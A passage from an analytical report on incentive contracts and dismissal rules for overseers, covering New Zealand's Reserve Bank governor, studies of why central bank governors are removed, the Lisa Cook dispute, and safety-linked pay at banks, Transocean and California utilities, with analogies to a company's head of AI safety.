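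Caygill agreed in 1990 that the Bank's budget could grow by 1 per cent a year, the middle of the inflation target range. The election came before Parliament had approved the deal, and his successor, Ruth Richardson, would not allow any growth. "You believe in price stability, prove it," she told Brash. Brash signed an agreement that set the budget at 56.7 million New Zealand dollars in each of the five years.

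If inflation had stayed at 5 per cent, roughly the rate when Caygill made his offer, this budget would have lost about 18 per cent of its purchasing power by the fifth year. At 1 per cent inflation it would have lost about 4 per cent. The bank as a whole, though not the governor personally, therefore faced something like Walsh's penalty. The penalty proved too weak to matter much, since by the last year of the agreement the bank was spending 38 per cent less than the limit and could also draw on its reserves. It had cut its staff from about 600 in the late 1980s to about 285 by 1999. Brash acknowledged that a government might try to weaken the bank's independence through the budget, but said that none had tried.

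### A target that moved upwards

The policy targets agreement changed again in December 1996, shortly after New Zealand's first election under proportional representation. The National Party had promised to keep the inflation target at 0 to 2 per cent. New Zealand First, which became its coalition partner, wanted inflation below the average of the country's trading partners. They compromised on 0 to 3 per cent and asked Brash whether he would sign. He thought the new range was still a reasonable definition of price stability and similar to targets elsewhere.

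The New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement* (1997) dates the governor's signature to 10 December 1996. Inflation for that calendar year was 2.4 per cent, above the old range but inside the new one. The coalition does not seem to have raised the limit to rescue him, since the parties had taken their positions before the election and the directors had already cleared him. But Walsh had warned that the threat of dismissal is weaker when the minister and governor can renegotiate the target at any time, and here they had raised the ceiling by half during a breach. They did so in public, as the Act required, and voters could judge the parties for it.

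Later changes, most of which Haworth and colleagues describe, made a miss harder to define:

| Date | Inflation target | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 0–2% by December 1992 | First agreement |
| December 1990 | 0–2% by December 1993 | New government wanted a slower reduction |
| December 1996 | 0–3% | Coalition compromise |
| 2002 | 1–3% over the medium term | A single year outside the range no longer clearly counted as a miss |
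| 2012 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | Midpoint became explicit |
| 2018 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | Bank also had to support maximum sustainable employment |

The midpoint of the range rose from 1 per cent to 1.5 and then to 2. The first agreement listed every permitted excuse, but the later agreements gave only examples, so a governor could argue that an unlisted event also qualified.

The flexibility was useful in 2008, when an oil shock pushed inflation to 5.1 per cent as the world economy entered a severe recession. The bank cut interest rates by 5.75 percentage points in a year even though inflation was well above its target, and inflation was back in the target range by 2012. A strict annual limit would have pushed the governor to keep rates higher and make the recession worse. In 2014 the bank made an ordinary forecasting mistake. It raised rates by one percentage point because it expected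 price pressure that never came, and inflation fell from 1.6 per cent to zero, below the bottom of the range. No governor lost the job for missing the target in either case.

### Did people believe the promise?

Output stagnated between 1989 and 1994 while unemployment rose above 10 per cent, according to Haworth and colleagues. Inflation could have fallen without much extra unemployment if unions and employers had believed the target from the start. The government was also cutting subsidies, tariffs and public sector jobs in those years, so monetary policy can have caused only part of the stagnation and unemployment.

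Walsh reviewed the early studies in 1995. Guy Debelle had concluded that the Act did not lower the economic cost of reducing inflation by making the reduction more credible. Andreas Fischer and A. Orr found no evidence that the bank's announcements or the new law had affected survey respondents' views of monetary conditions. Svensson's test rejected the hypothesis that the public believed the target before mid-1992, when inflation had already been in the target range for more than six months. This evidence suggests that the bank had to lower inflation before the public would believe its target.

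Michael Hutchison reached a more favourable result by comparing the public's inflation expectations with the bank's forecasts. The average gap between them narrowed after the Act. This comparison matters because inflation fell faster than the bank had predicted. Suppose the bank forecasts 4 per cent, a shopkeeper believes it, and inflation turns out to be 2 per cent. A researcher who compares the shopkeeper's expectation only with actual inflation will wrongly conclude that the shopkeeper did not trust the bank.

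Hutchison's result is consistent with the Act having helped, but it doesn't show that the threat of dismissal was the reason. The gap could also have narrowed because the bank and the public were watching the same falling inflation figures. Much of the fall in inflation came before the Act took effect, after the bank received instructions in 1988 or earlier to aim for 0 to 2 per cent. Brash acknowledged that other countries with poor records also reached low inflation without a law like New Zealand's.

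The Act may have done more to preserve low inflation than to bring it about. By the 1996 election, six of the seven main parties had named an inflation target, and none of the targets was above about 3.5 per cent. In a survey that year, which the bank had not commissioned, 42 per cent of people thought the Act had been good for the country and 17 per cent thought it harmful. A minister facing those voters had some reason to enforce the agreement, or at least to hesitate before abandoning it openly. A company's promise about AI safety would need similar pressure from customers or regulators.

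### From one governor to a committee

The Act concentrated power in the governor so that the public would know whom to blame. Reddell argued in 2015 that this had gone too far. He could think of no other post in New Zealand public life with so much individual power and no practical right of appeal. A higher court can reverse a judge's decision to send someone to prison, and a minister depends on the confidence of the prime minister.

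He also thought the designers had imagined a simpler job. In the late 1980s officials expected monetary policy to become fairly technical once inflation was low, and they paid little attention to how the same governor would regulate banks. By 2015 the Reserve Bank had wide discretion in several areas. An inflation target doesn't measure how well a governor supervises banks, so the contract covered a shrinking share of the work over which the governor had sole authority. A head of AI safety responsible for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-improving models could be in a similar position if the contract measured performance on only one of them.

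Reform came in stages. *On the new PTA*, a 2018 post on Reddell's blog Croaking Cassandra, described a plan to let the minister set the target alone, after receiving published advice from the bank and the Treasury. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* became law that December and took full effect by April 2019. It gave the decisions to a Monetary Policy Committee and added employment to price stability as an objective. The governor no longer had a single goal, sole authority or a target that he had signed. Each change had some merit, but together they removed most of what had made New Zealand's arrangement resemble a performance contract.

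The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* then replaced the bank's board, which mainly monitored the governor, with one that governed the bank. The Monetary Policy Committee kept control of interest rates.

Under the new system, inflation rose to 7.3 per cent in the year to June 2022, more than twice the top of the target range, after the bank had cut interest rates and bought bonds during the pandemic. In 1995, an excess of 0.2 percentage points had led to a formal inquiry into whether Brash should be dismissed. The government reappointed Adrian Orr as governor for a second five-year term from March 2023, while inflation was still far above the target.

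Orr's case was somewhat different. Prices were rising quickly in most rich countries, the target applied over the medium term, the bank also had an employment objective, and Orr shared the decisions with a committee. Any of these could justify keeping him. They also show that by 2022 a governor had many defences that were not available under the first agreement. Reappointing Orr may have made dismissal harder still, if Croaking Cassandra was right to doubt that the government could dismiss him for failures in a term that had ended.

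A new government removed the employment objective in December 2023. Orr resigned in March 2025, with about three years of his term left, after a disagreement over the bank's funding. He was the first governor to leave early under the new arrangements, and he left because of the budget, which Brash had identified as a possible weak point, rather than a missed target. Inflation was then about 2.2 per cent, close to the middle of the target range. Brash's job had been at risk at the same rate thirty years earlier.

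Anna Breman succeeded him as permanent governor in December 2025. She promised a "laser focus" on low and stable inflation and wanted the bank to be more open about how it decides interest rates, according to RNZ's *Reserve Bank governor Anna Breman appears before Parliament's Finance and Expenditure Committee*. In mid-2026 the bank still had an inflation target of 1 to 3 per cent over the medium term, with a focus on 2 per cent, and the 2021 Act was still in force. An independent review of monetary policy during the pandemic was under way, and in May 2026 Croaking Cassandra (2026) published material for David Archer, who was working on the review. Orr had left more than a year earlier, so the review could affect his reputation but not his job.

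## Cross-country studies: why governors are removed and what follows

New Zealand never dismissed a governor for missing the inflation target, so its history cannot show what happens when a government does so. Other governments have replaced governors often enough for economists to compare the cases.

### Inflation, elections and the chance of losing the job

The simplest measure is the turnover rate, the number of times a central bank changes its governor divided by the number of years. If terms last five years, a rate of 0.2 is normal, and a rate of 0.5 means the average governor lasts only two years. Many economists treated a high rate as a sign of political control, because a government can ignore a law that grants the central bank independence.

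Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, collected data on governors' terms of office in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and modelled the chance that a governor would be replaced in a given year. The chance was higher when inflation was higher, when more of the term had passed, when there was more political and regime instability, and when there was an election.

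High inflation makes a governor's removal more likely, as one would expect if governments applied a dismissal rule. But so do elections and coups, which don't measure how well the governor has done the job. The effect of inflation could also arise because governments demand low interest rates and then blame the governor when prices rise.

Some of these governors had reached the end of their terms, which may happen to fall near elections. *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), by the same three economists, covers 1970 to 2005 and excludes these cases by counting only replacements before the legal term ended. Instability and elections still made a replacement more likely, so politics affects early departures as well as the choice of who gets the next term.

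If governments dismiss governors because of high inflation, the turnover rate is a poor measure of how political control affects inflation. Suppose that governments dismiss 10 per cent of governors in a year of low inflation and 30 per cent in a year of high inflation, and that the dismissals have no effect on prices. Countries with persistently high inflation will then have three times the turnover of countries with persistently low inflation, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that political interference caused the inflation. When Dreher and his colleagues allowed for this in a comparison across countries, the link between turnover and inflation was no longer statistically significant. An earlier paper, *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), had found that turnover was significant only when the sample included countries with high inflation.

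This doesn't prove that political removals are harmless, because the turnover rate also counts governors who retire or fall ill. It also misses cases where the threat of dismissal works, since a governor who keeps inflation low for fear of losing the job finishes the term like any other. Turnover studies can therefore show how governments have used the power to remove governors, but not how much inflation that power has prevented.

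### Using news reports to find the motive

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) tried to separate political departures from routine ones among all 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They classed a change as routine if it followed clear rules and the news mentioned neither government displeasure with the old governor nor political favour towards the new one. All three then independently read the coverage of the remaining cases. They classed a case as routine if they agreed that a personal scandal had caused the departure, and as politically motivated otherwise.

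Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 is an example from the political group. For two decades every governor had received a two-year extension after the first term, but Rajan left without one after several weeks of public attacks. Philipp Hildebrand's resignation from the Swiss National Bank in 2012 counted as routine. His wife had bought $504,000 shortly before the bank capped the Swiss franc, and Bolhuis and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had used the scandal to change the bank's policy.

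Of the 132 changes of governor, 50 were classed as political. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies, and in four countries it was at least three quarters. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Half of the governors appointed in political changes had belonged to a political party at some point, compared with 18 per cent of those appointed in routine changes.

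A central bank's legal independence had almost no relation to how often its governors changed for political reasons. Bolhuis and colleagues also cite earlier research linking reforms that increased central bank independence to more political appointments. A government that can no longer give the bank orders may choose a governor who will do what it wants anyway. A company that gave its head of AI safety strong protection against dismissal would likewise have more reason to appoint someone unlikely to oppose it.

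The method has no category for governors dismissed for missing the target. News reports of such a dismissal would mention the government's displeasure but no scandal, so it would probably count as political. The political group also includes governors who finished their terms and were succeeded by a government ally. The paper is good evidence that governments often interfere with the post, but it can't show what share of dismissals were deserved.

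### What forecasters and households infer

Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries after a political change of governor with countries that had no change at the time. They excluded Venezuela and Ukraine from this comparison, along with political changes during wars, currency pegs and short-term IMF lending programmes. Short-term interest rates fell after a political change, while inflation and expected inflation rose. Economic growth also increased for a time, although forecasters expected no significant change in the government's budget balance. This temporary growth is roughly what a government in Walsh's model hopes to gain when it gives in to the temptation to inflate.

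Professional forecasters had less trust in governors who arrived through a political change. When inflation turned out one percentage point higher than forecasters had predicted, they raised their forecast for the following year by 0.79 points under these governors and by 0.36 points otherwise. They also expected these governors to raise interest rates by only about 0.5 points for each extra point of expected inflation, compared with 0.73 points for governors who arrived through a routine change.

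The effect of replacing a governor for political reasons depended heavily on whom the government chose as successor. Bolhuis and colleagues called a governor "unorthodox" if they favoured unconventional tools, applied rules loosely or were willing to coordinate with the finance ministry. Within two years of a political change that brought in an unorthodox governor, expected inflation five years ahead rose by about 1 percentage point more than in a comparison group. It hardly moved when the new governor was orthodox. Forecasters seem to worry little about a political removal if the successor looks competent.

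Bolhuis and colleagues say that classifying motives requires significant judgement and that the estimated effects on inflation are very uncertain. The estimates could also be biased if governments interfere because the economy is already getting worse. The paper adjusts for earlier trends in inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates, but exchange rates were already moving before the changes of governor, so the exchange-rate results may still be biased.

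The label "unorthodox" may also partly reflect the inflation it is supposed to explain. The team used a language model to collect newspaper articles from each governor's whole term, whereas the political label relied only on articles from around the time of the change. Journalists may be quicker to call a governor unorthodox once inflation is out of control.

People can also become less certain about inflation when a central banker resigns rather than being removed. Tillmann and Grebe (2026), in *Inflation Expectations and a Conservative Central Banker*, studied the unexpected resignation of Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, in 2021. Weidmann was only one member of the European Central Bank's Governing Council, but he was known for his strict views on inflation. Survey evidence suggests that the news made individuals much less certain about future inflation. Some of the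 reaction to a political removal may therefore come from losing a strict governor rather than from what the public learns about the government.

### Little evidence on pay

There is very little evidence on whether a governor's pay affects performance. Frisell, Roszbach and Spagnolo (2008), in *Governing the Governors*, used research on company boards and managers to study central banks, but there is no established cross-country estimate of how linking a governor's pay to inflation affects inflation. Such an estimate would need a reasonable number of governors paid this way, and even New Zealand decided against inflation-linked pay.

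Comparing ordinary salaries would not help much. A country with 20 per cent inflation has to raise its governor's salary by about 20 per cent a year to preserve its value, so large pay rises would appear to go with bad results. Nobody has therefore properly tested Walsh's linear contract on governors, and it remains a theoretical proposal.

### Removing a Federal Reserve governor "for cause"

The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered terms of up to 14 years, and the president may remove one only "for cause". WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) explains this as neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Missing an inflation target is not obviously either, so the clause gives governors more protection than New Zealand's 1989 Act did. No president had tried to use the clause until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced he was firing Lisa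 Cook.

Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, had accused Cook of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had declared homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her primary residence, which can earn a borrower better terms (Los Angeles Times, *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor*, 2026). Cook denied the accusation. Her lawyer said the description of the Georgia flat was an isolated notation and that an earlier application to the same lender had called it a vacation home. Prosecutors had filed no charges by October 2026 (KSAT, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and Cook said the accusation was a pretext for removing her because she had resisted.

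On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the notice of the charges and the chance to answer them that the law required. Allowing him to remove her without these, he wrote, would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in AP, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they amounted to cause. On the same day it ruled that presidents could fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, despite laws that required cause.

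Roberts added in a footnote that Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure. The White House sent Cook a formal notice in August and set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" in October. All three members were Trump appointees, and one of them, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said there was cause to remove her. Cook's lawyer asked what legal standard of cause the committee would use and complained that the White House had not addressed the question, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

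On 17 November 2026 Cook's lawyer released a letter refusing to take part in the hearing the White House had set for 14 December. *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that officials had threatened to go ahead without her and reserved the right to hold her absence against her. She was still a governor then, 15 months after Trump first tried to fire her.

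None of the published allegations concerned Cook's work at the Federal Reserve. A clause that covers any past misconduct lets a government choose whose past to investigate. Suppose one governor in ten has an irregularity in their old paperwork, regardless of their views on interest rates. If the government searches only the records of governors who refuse to cut rates, every dismissal will have a genuine ground and every dismissed governor will have opposed a cut. Cook's lawyers made a similar argument when they cited reports that four members of Trump's cabinet had filed comparable mortgage applications without anyone suggesting wrongdoing.

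Bolhuis and colleagues would have trouble classifying a removal like this one. They would group it with Hildebrand's resignation if they believed the accusation was the real reason, or with Rajan's departure if they believed Cook.

An investigation can also put pressure on an official who keeps the job. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, over the renovation of the Fed's buildings. Many investors and economists saw this as an attempt to force interest rates down, according to the Financial Times' *US supreme court blocks Donald Trump from sacking Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The department dropped the inquiry in April 2026 after a Republican lawmaker threatened to hold up the nomination of Powell's successor.

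The dispute is only one case, and its outcome is uncertain. So far it shows that a for-cause clause can delay a determined president when a court is willing to enforce it. It also shows that a right to a hearing gives limited protection when the person who wants the removal chooses the panel.

### When blocking a release costs the head their job

Those who can dismiss a head of AI safety for failure can also use that power to punish resistance, so the head would have to consider both risks. Suppose a profitable model has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm that investigators would trace to the head's approval, and the contract requires dismissal if this happens. Suppose also that blocking it carries a 20 per cent chance of dismissal for another stated reason, such as an old expense claim or a "reorganisation". With these invented numbers, the head is more likely to keep the job by approving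 the model. The removal clause encourages caution only if blocking a model is less likely to end in dismissal than approving a dangerous one.

Stricter dismissal procedures can make blocking a model safer for the head than approving it. If the company had to state its reasons in advance and prove them to people outside management, the risk of dismissal for blocking might fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The same procedures would also protect some heads who deserved dismissal, but even if they halved the risk from approving, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, it would still be slightly higher than the risk from blocking.

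The clause should therefore limit the grounds for removal to the head's work and serious misconduct. It should also say what triggers an investigation, such as an accident above a stated size, so that the chief executive cannot start one just because the head made an unwelcome decision. In Brash's case, the trigger was the published inflation figure.

A head of AI safety can be protected from dismissal without being judged by a single number. Hansen (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, studied up to 142 countries from 1970 to 2012 and found that banking crises raised unemployment more where central banks were highly independent. He argued that these central banks were too slow to help because they focused mainly on inflation. The damage was smaller where the law did not put controlling inflation above employment, and inflation was no higher in these countries. Hansen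 still considered limits on political dismissal essential. A company could likewise make its head of safety hard to remove while reviewing all of their work, including work on dangers that no published measure covers.

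## Studies of safety-linked pay in banks and hazardous industries

Banks have long employed people to restrain colleagues who make money for the bank. A chief risk officer monitors risks across the whole bank and, like a head of AI safety, has to object to profitable business before anything has gone wrong. In both jobs, serious failures are rare and usually have many contributors. Oil companies, mines and electricity utilities face the same difficulty, and some have tied pay to safety for years.

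### Banks that gave their risk officers more standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether US banks with more powerful risk officers ran fewer dangerous risks. They studied 72 listed banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and read their filings back to 1994. From these they built an index with six components:

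- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The study measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk was 4.7 per cent across the sample.

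An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's index was associated with 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year, or 13.2 per cent lower when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself over time. By the larger estimate, a fall of 4.7 per cent on a bad day would instead be about 4.1 per cent. Banks with a high index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that result disappeared once the study accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

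A cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer could be a sign of caution rather than its cause. The bias can also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks may strengthen its controls first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, did not strengthen their controls more than others afterward and had weaker controls over the following decade. Banks seem to have lasting habits about risk, which supports the first explanation.

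Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for habits that never change, but not for a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index of risk controls from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A higher predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk. This method works only if the other banks' reforms affect a bank's risk solely through its own controls, which may not be true because banks of similar size may share regulators and lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli say it is very hard to tell whether stronger controls reduce risk or whether a preference for less risk leads to both.

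The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on the whole index. US companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among these in about a fifth of cases. In the other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the risk officer earned just less than the fifth-highest earner. When they separated relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, higher relative pay was associated with higher profits during the crisis, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither pay nor oversight had a statistically significant link with tail risk. So an AI company that doubled its head of safety's salary and changed nothing else would have little reason to expect fewer accidents.

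The index also leaves out what the risk officer's bonus depended on, so a bank could score highly even if that bonus rose with trading profits. The study therefore supports giving a safety officer a senior rank and a competent board committee, but it is not evidence about whether a penalty like Walsh's would work.

A bank can also appoint a chief risk officer without giving that person any power. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required large banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance. An AI company could likewise appoint a head of safety only to satisfy regulators.

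### Keeping pay away from profits, and taking it back

The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to pay control staff, such as risk officers, for achieving the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business they oversee performs. This is meant to keep banks from rewarding risk officers for approving risks. The board's pay committee must also directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The separation is incomplete because the directive also requires large banks to pay at least half of most bonuses in shares or similar instruments. Control staff are not exempt, so a risk officer who blocks a profitable deal can reduce the value of their own bonus.

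The directive also makes banks defer at least 40 per cent of a senior risk-taker's bonus, and 60 per cent of a very large one, for several years. A bank can cancel the deferred part if harm comes to light, a step bankers call malus. Clawback in the strict sense means recovering money already paid.

Britain went further, deferring bonuses for the most senior managers for about seven years and allowing clawback for up to ten. In October 2025 its regulators cut the deferral period to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff. In the earlier AI example, the best date for paying the bonus was about nine and a half years after release. Regulators concerned only with catching slow failures would probably not have chosen a period as short as four years.

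The main US rule on recovering executives' bonuses covers accounting errors rather than safety failures. Since December 2023, listed companies that correct their accounts have had to recover bonuses from executives who would have earned less under the corrected figures, even if the executives were not at fault. The rule applies only to pay based on financial measures, and a company that caused a fatal explosion but reported its cost accurately would not have to recover anything under it.

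Banks seldom take back pay that an executive has already received. Wells Fargo is the best-known exception. Its staff, trying to meet sales targets, had opened perhaps millions of accounts that customers never asked for. In 2016 and 2017 the board took about $69 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and about $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business. The bank had already paid out only about $28 million of the total. The rest was shares and options that it could cancel.

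An employer can cancel pay it still holds simply by deciding to, but to recover pay it has already handed over, it may have to sue a former employee who has spent the money and explain in court what went wrong. Cancellation would therefore be the more believable threat for a head of AI safety with large unvested shareholdings, provided that the company did not let the shares vest before anyone could know whether its models were safe.

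### Personal injuries and major accidents

A major accident usually begins when a pipe, tank or well releases something it was meant to contain. Preventing such releases, which engineers call process safety, takes different measures from preventing personal injuries such as falls and cuts. Gloves and handrails reduce injuries, but they do nothing about a corroded pipe or a pressure alarm that operators have learned to ignore. A refinery that cuts spending on maintenance can therefore have fewer injuries each year while an explosion becomes more likely.

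An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005. *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014) cites analyses that found senior executives' incentives had worked against process safety. *Do incentives work?*, also by Maslen and Hopkins, reports that companies had historically left indicators of major-accident risk out of their bonus schemes. After the BP disasters, companies were advised to include them.

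For their book *Risky Rewards*, the sociologists Hopkins and Maslen studied bonus arrangements in eleven companies in hazardous industries. They found that bonuses for financial performance generally outweighed those for safety, often overwhelmingly for the most senior people. For example, if an executive can earn $1 million for meeting profit targets and $100,000 for safety, and postponing maintenance raises the profit bonus by 15 per cent, the executive gains $50,000 even after losing the whole safety bonus. The relative size of the bonuses also signals to the executive that safety matters less to the company than profit.

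Hopkins and Maslen considered deferring bonuses for some years, as banks do, and rewarding people for indicators of how well they manage catastrophic risk, such as the number of overdue inspections on safety-critical equipment or the number of times a tank came close to overflowing. These events happen often enough to count and are part of the chain of causes that can lead to an explosion. A study of managers' motivations in eleven companies can show how managers think about their bonuses, but not whether any bonus prevented an explosion, since even badly run plants may go decades without one.

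### Transocean's best year

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil leaked from the well for almost three months. The following spring, the company told shareholders that, by certain statistical measures, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called this the corporate public relations blunder of the year.

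The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked how Transocean had reached that conclusion, and the company's replies explain the bonus formula in unusual detail. Safety determined a quarter of each senior executive's annual cash bonus. Half of that quarter depended on the injury rate, the number of injuries needing more than first aid, plus deaths, for every 200,000 hours worked. The other half depended on a measure of how much harm incidents could have done. Each incident received points according to its potential severity, from 1 for a case needing first aid to 30 for a death, and the company divided the total by hours worked in the same way. These are the figures that Transocean (2011) gave for the last four years:

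| Year | Deaths | Injury rate | Potential severity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0 | 0.90 | 32.79 |
| 2008 | 2 | 0.86 | 34.01 |
| 2009 | 4 | 0.77 | 41.49 |
| 2010 | 9 | 0.74 | 35.35 |

The injury rate fell and the number of deaths rose every year. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a merger enlarged the fleet from 2008 and deaths are few enough that chance affects the total. But nine deaths equalled the highest total in the eleven years that Transocean reported. The severity measure was also too new to support a strong claim about the company's history. Transocean began using it in 2007 and adopted a stricter method in 2009, under which the 2008 figure would have been about 43.5.

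The explosion raised the fleet's severity rate for 2010 only slightly, from about 33.5 to 35.35, which was still better than the target of 38. The Deepwater Horizon's own rate was 677.7, about 19 times the fleet's, but the rig had worked only 113,000 of the fleet's 40 million hours. The formula counted one death as much as ten injuries that needed medical treatment. It excluded the two contractors who died, because it covered only employees, and it also excluded the oil spill.

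These figures imply that, under the formula, the disaster would have reduced the bonus of the chief executive, Steven Newman, by a little over $50,000. His target bonus works out at about $835,000. The severity measure paid 135 per cent of its target amount and would have paid about 159 per cent without the explosion, a difference of about $25,000. The nine deaths were also among the roughly 150 cases counted in the injury rate, and by raising that rate they would have cost him nearly $30,000 more.

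The board's pay committee then used its discretion to pay senior executives nothing for the injury rate, as Newman himself had recommended. This cut the safety payout from 115 per cent of target to 67.4 per cent and cost him about another $100,000. Transocean paid nothing for two financial measures that year, and the overall bonus was 44.8 per cent of target. About 17 of those percentage points came from safety and the other 28 from introducing new business software on time.

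Newman received a bonus of $374,062 in a package that the Associated Press valued at $5.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). The safety part of the bonus was about $141,000, or 2.4 per cent of the package, so even a perfect measure of blowout risk would have had little influence.

The committee's use of its discretion was also hard to predict, and executives would have struggled to work out how much a death would reduce their pay. The committee cancelled the safety payout for 2008, when two people died, and the entire bonus for 2009, when four people died in separate accidents within a short time. After the worst disaster in the company's history, it cancelled less than half of the safety payout and gave the executive who had led the response an extra $75,000.

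Transocean said its claim accurately reflected figures for the whole fleet, and perhaps it did, since about 130 other rigs may have had a good year. But the company was wrong to treat a count made up mostly of ordinary injuries as evidence about the danger of a blowout. The contract let the executives keep their safety bonuses, but public anger led them to give the money up. Within days they announced that they would donate the bonuses, about $250,000 in all, to the victims' families, as reported in SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011).

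### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Transocean's rig managers wrote the incident reports and entered the details that determined each severity score. The company reviewed their work, and its letters contain no sign that they cheated. But such a measure depends on people being willing to report incidents, and a bonus tied to it can make them less willing.

Researchers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health assessed the safety culture of five mines. Four offered every miner money or a gift if nobody at the mine reported an injury for a period such as a month, according to E&MJ's *Why Miners Report or Do Not Report Safety Relevant Information*. The mining companies generally believed that bonuses improved performance, but the article warns that badly designed ones can undermine reporting and even lead to more unsafe behaviour.

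Group rewards put heavy pressure on injured workers not to report their injuries. Suppose 200 miners will each receive $100 if the month passes without a reported injury. A miner who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs workmates $19,900, and they will know who reported it. The miner may instead keep working with the sprain, which can make it worse, and the mine loses the chance to fix the cause. Deaths can't be kept quiet, so the figures become least reliable for the small accidents that could have served as warnings.

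Interviews at energy companies suggest the same. Many interviewees supported including safety figures in the cash bonus because this signalled that safety mattered alongside production and profit. But such schemes may appear to succeed only because people are under pressure not to report incidents, according to SHP (2022), a British health and safety magazine. Some interviewees preferred to reward safety activities at each site. Activities are harder to conceal than injuries, although a manager can still meet a target for inspections by rushing them.

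This evidence shows that workers have a motive to hide injuries and that people in these industries recognise it, but not how many injuries workers hide. To find out, a researcher would need a second count that the bonus does not affect, such as hospital visits or insurance claims. If both counts fall after a company introduces the bonus, the workplace has probably become safer. If only the company's count falls, workers are probably reporting fewer of their injuries.

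A rougher check is to compare minor injuries with severe ones. A bonus that makes people more careful should prevent broken legs as well as bruises. If bruises disappear from the records but broken legs do not, underreporting is the more likely explanation. A board could apply the same test to an AI company whose minor incident reports fell sharply after it started paying bonuses for low incident counts, but there are so few serious incidents that the test might take a long time.

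### California's utilities

Power lines can start wildfires when they fall or when branches touch them. In 2018 equipment belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started a fire that killed 85 people in northern California. The following year the state passed AB 1054, which offered a safety certificate to utilities that met certain conditions. The certificate makes it easier for them to recover the costs of a wildfire.

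One condition is that a state office approves how the utility pays its executives. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a pay structure that promotes safety as a priority, with performance measures that are "measurable and enforceable". The structure may tie all incentive pay to safety and cancel it if the utility causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone. The utility must also have a board safety committee whose members have relevant experience.

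The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) carries out the review. It approves the structure of executives' pay but does not set their salaries. The submissions are public, and consumer groups and the state's Public Advocates Office have objected to several. Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* includes one refusal, in April 2021, of a plan from a small utility, Bear Valley. The company submitted a revised plan the next month, and the office approved it in August. In December 2025 the office approved the pay structures of all three large utilities and Bear Valley (Energy Safety 2025), and in May 2026 it published draft guidelines for the next round.

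PG&E is the best recent example in favour of safety-linked pay. The utility cut the number of fires it had to report to its regulator by more than 40 per cent in 2025 and went a third straight year without its equipment causing a major fire, according to its *2026 Joint Proxy Statement* (2026). Its short-term bonus plan paid 139 per cent of target, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary.

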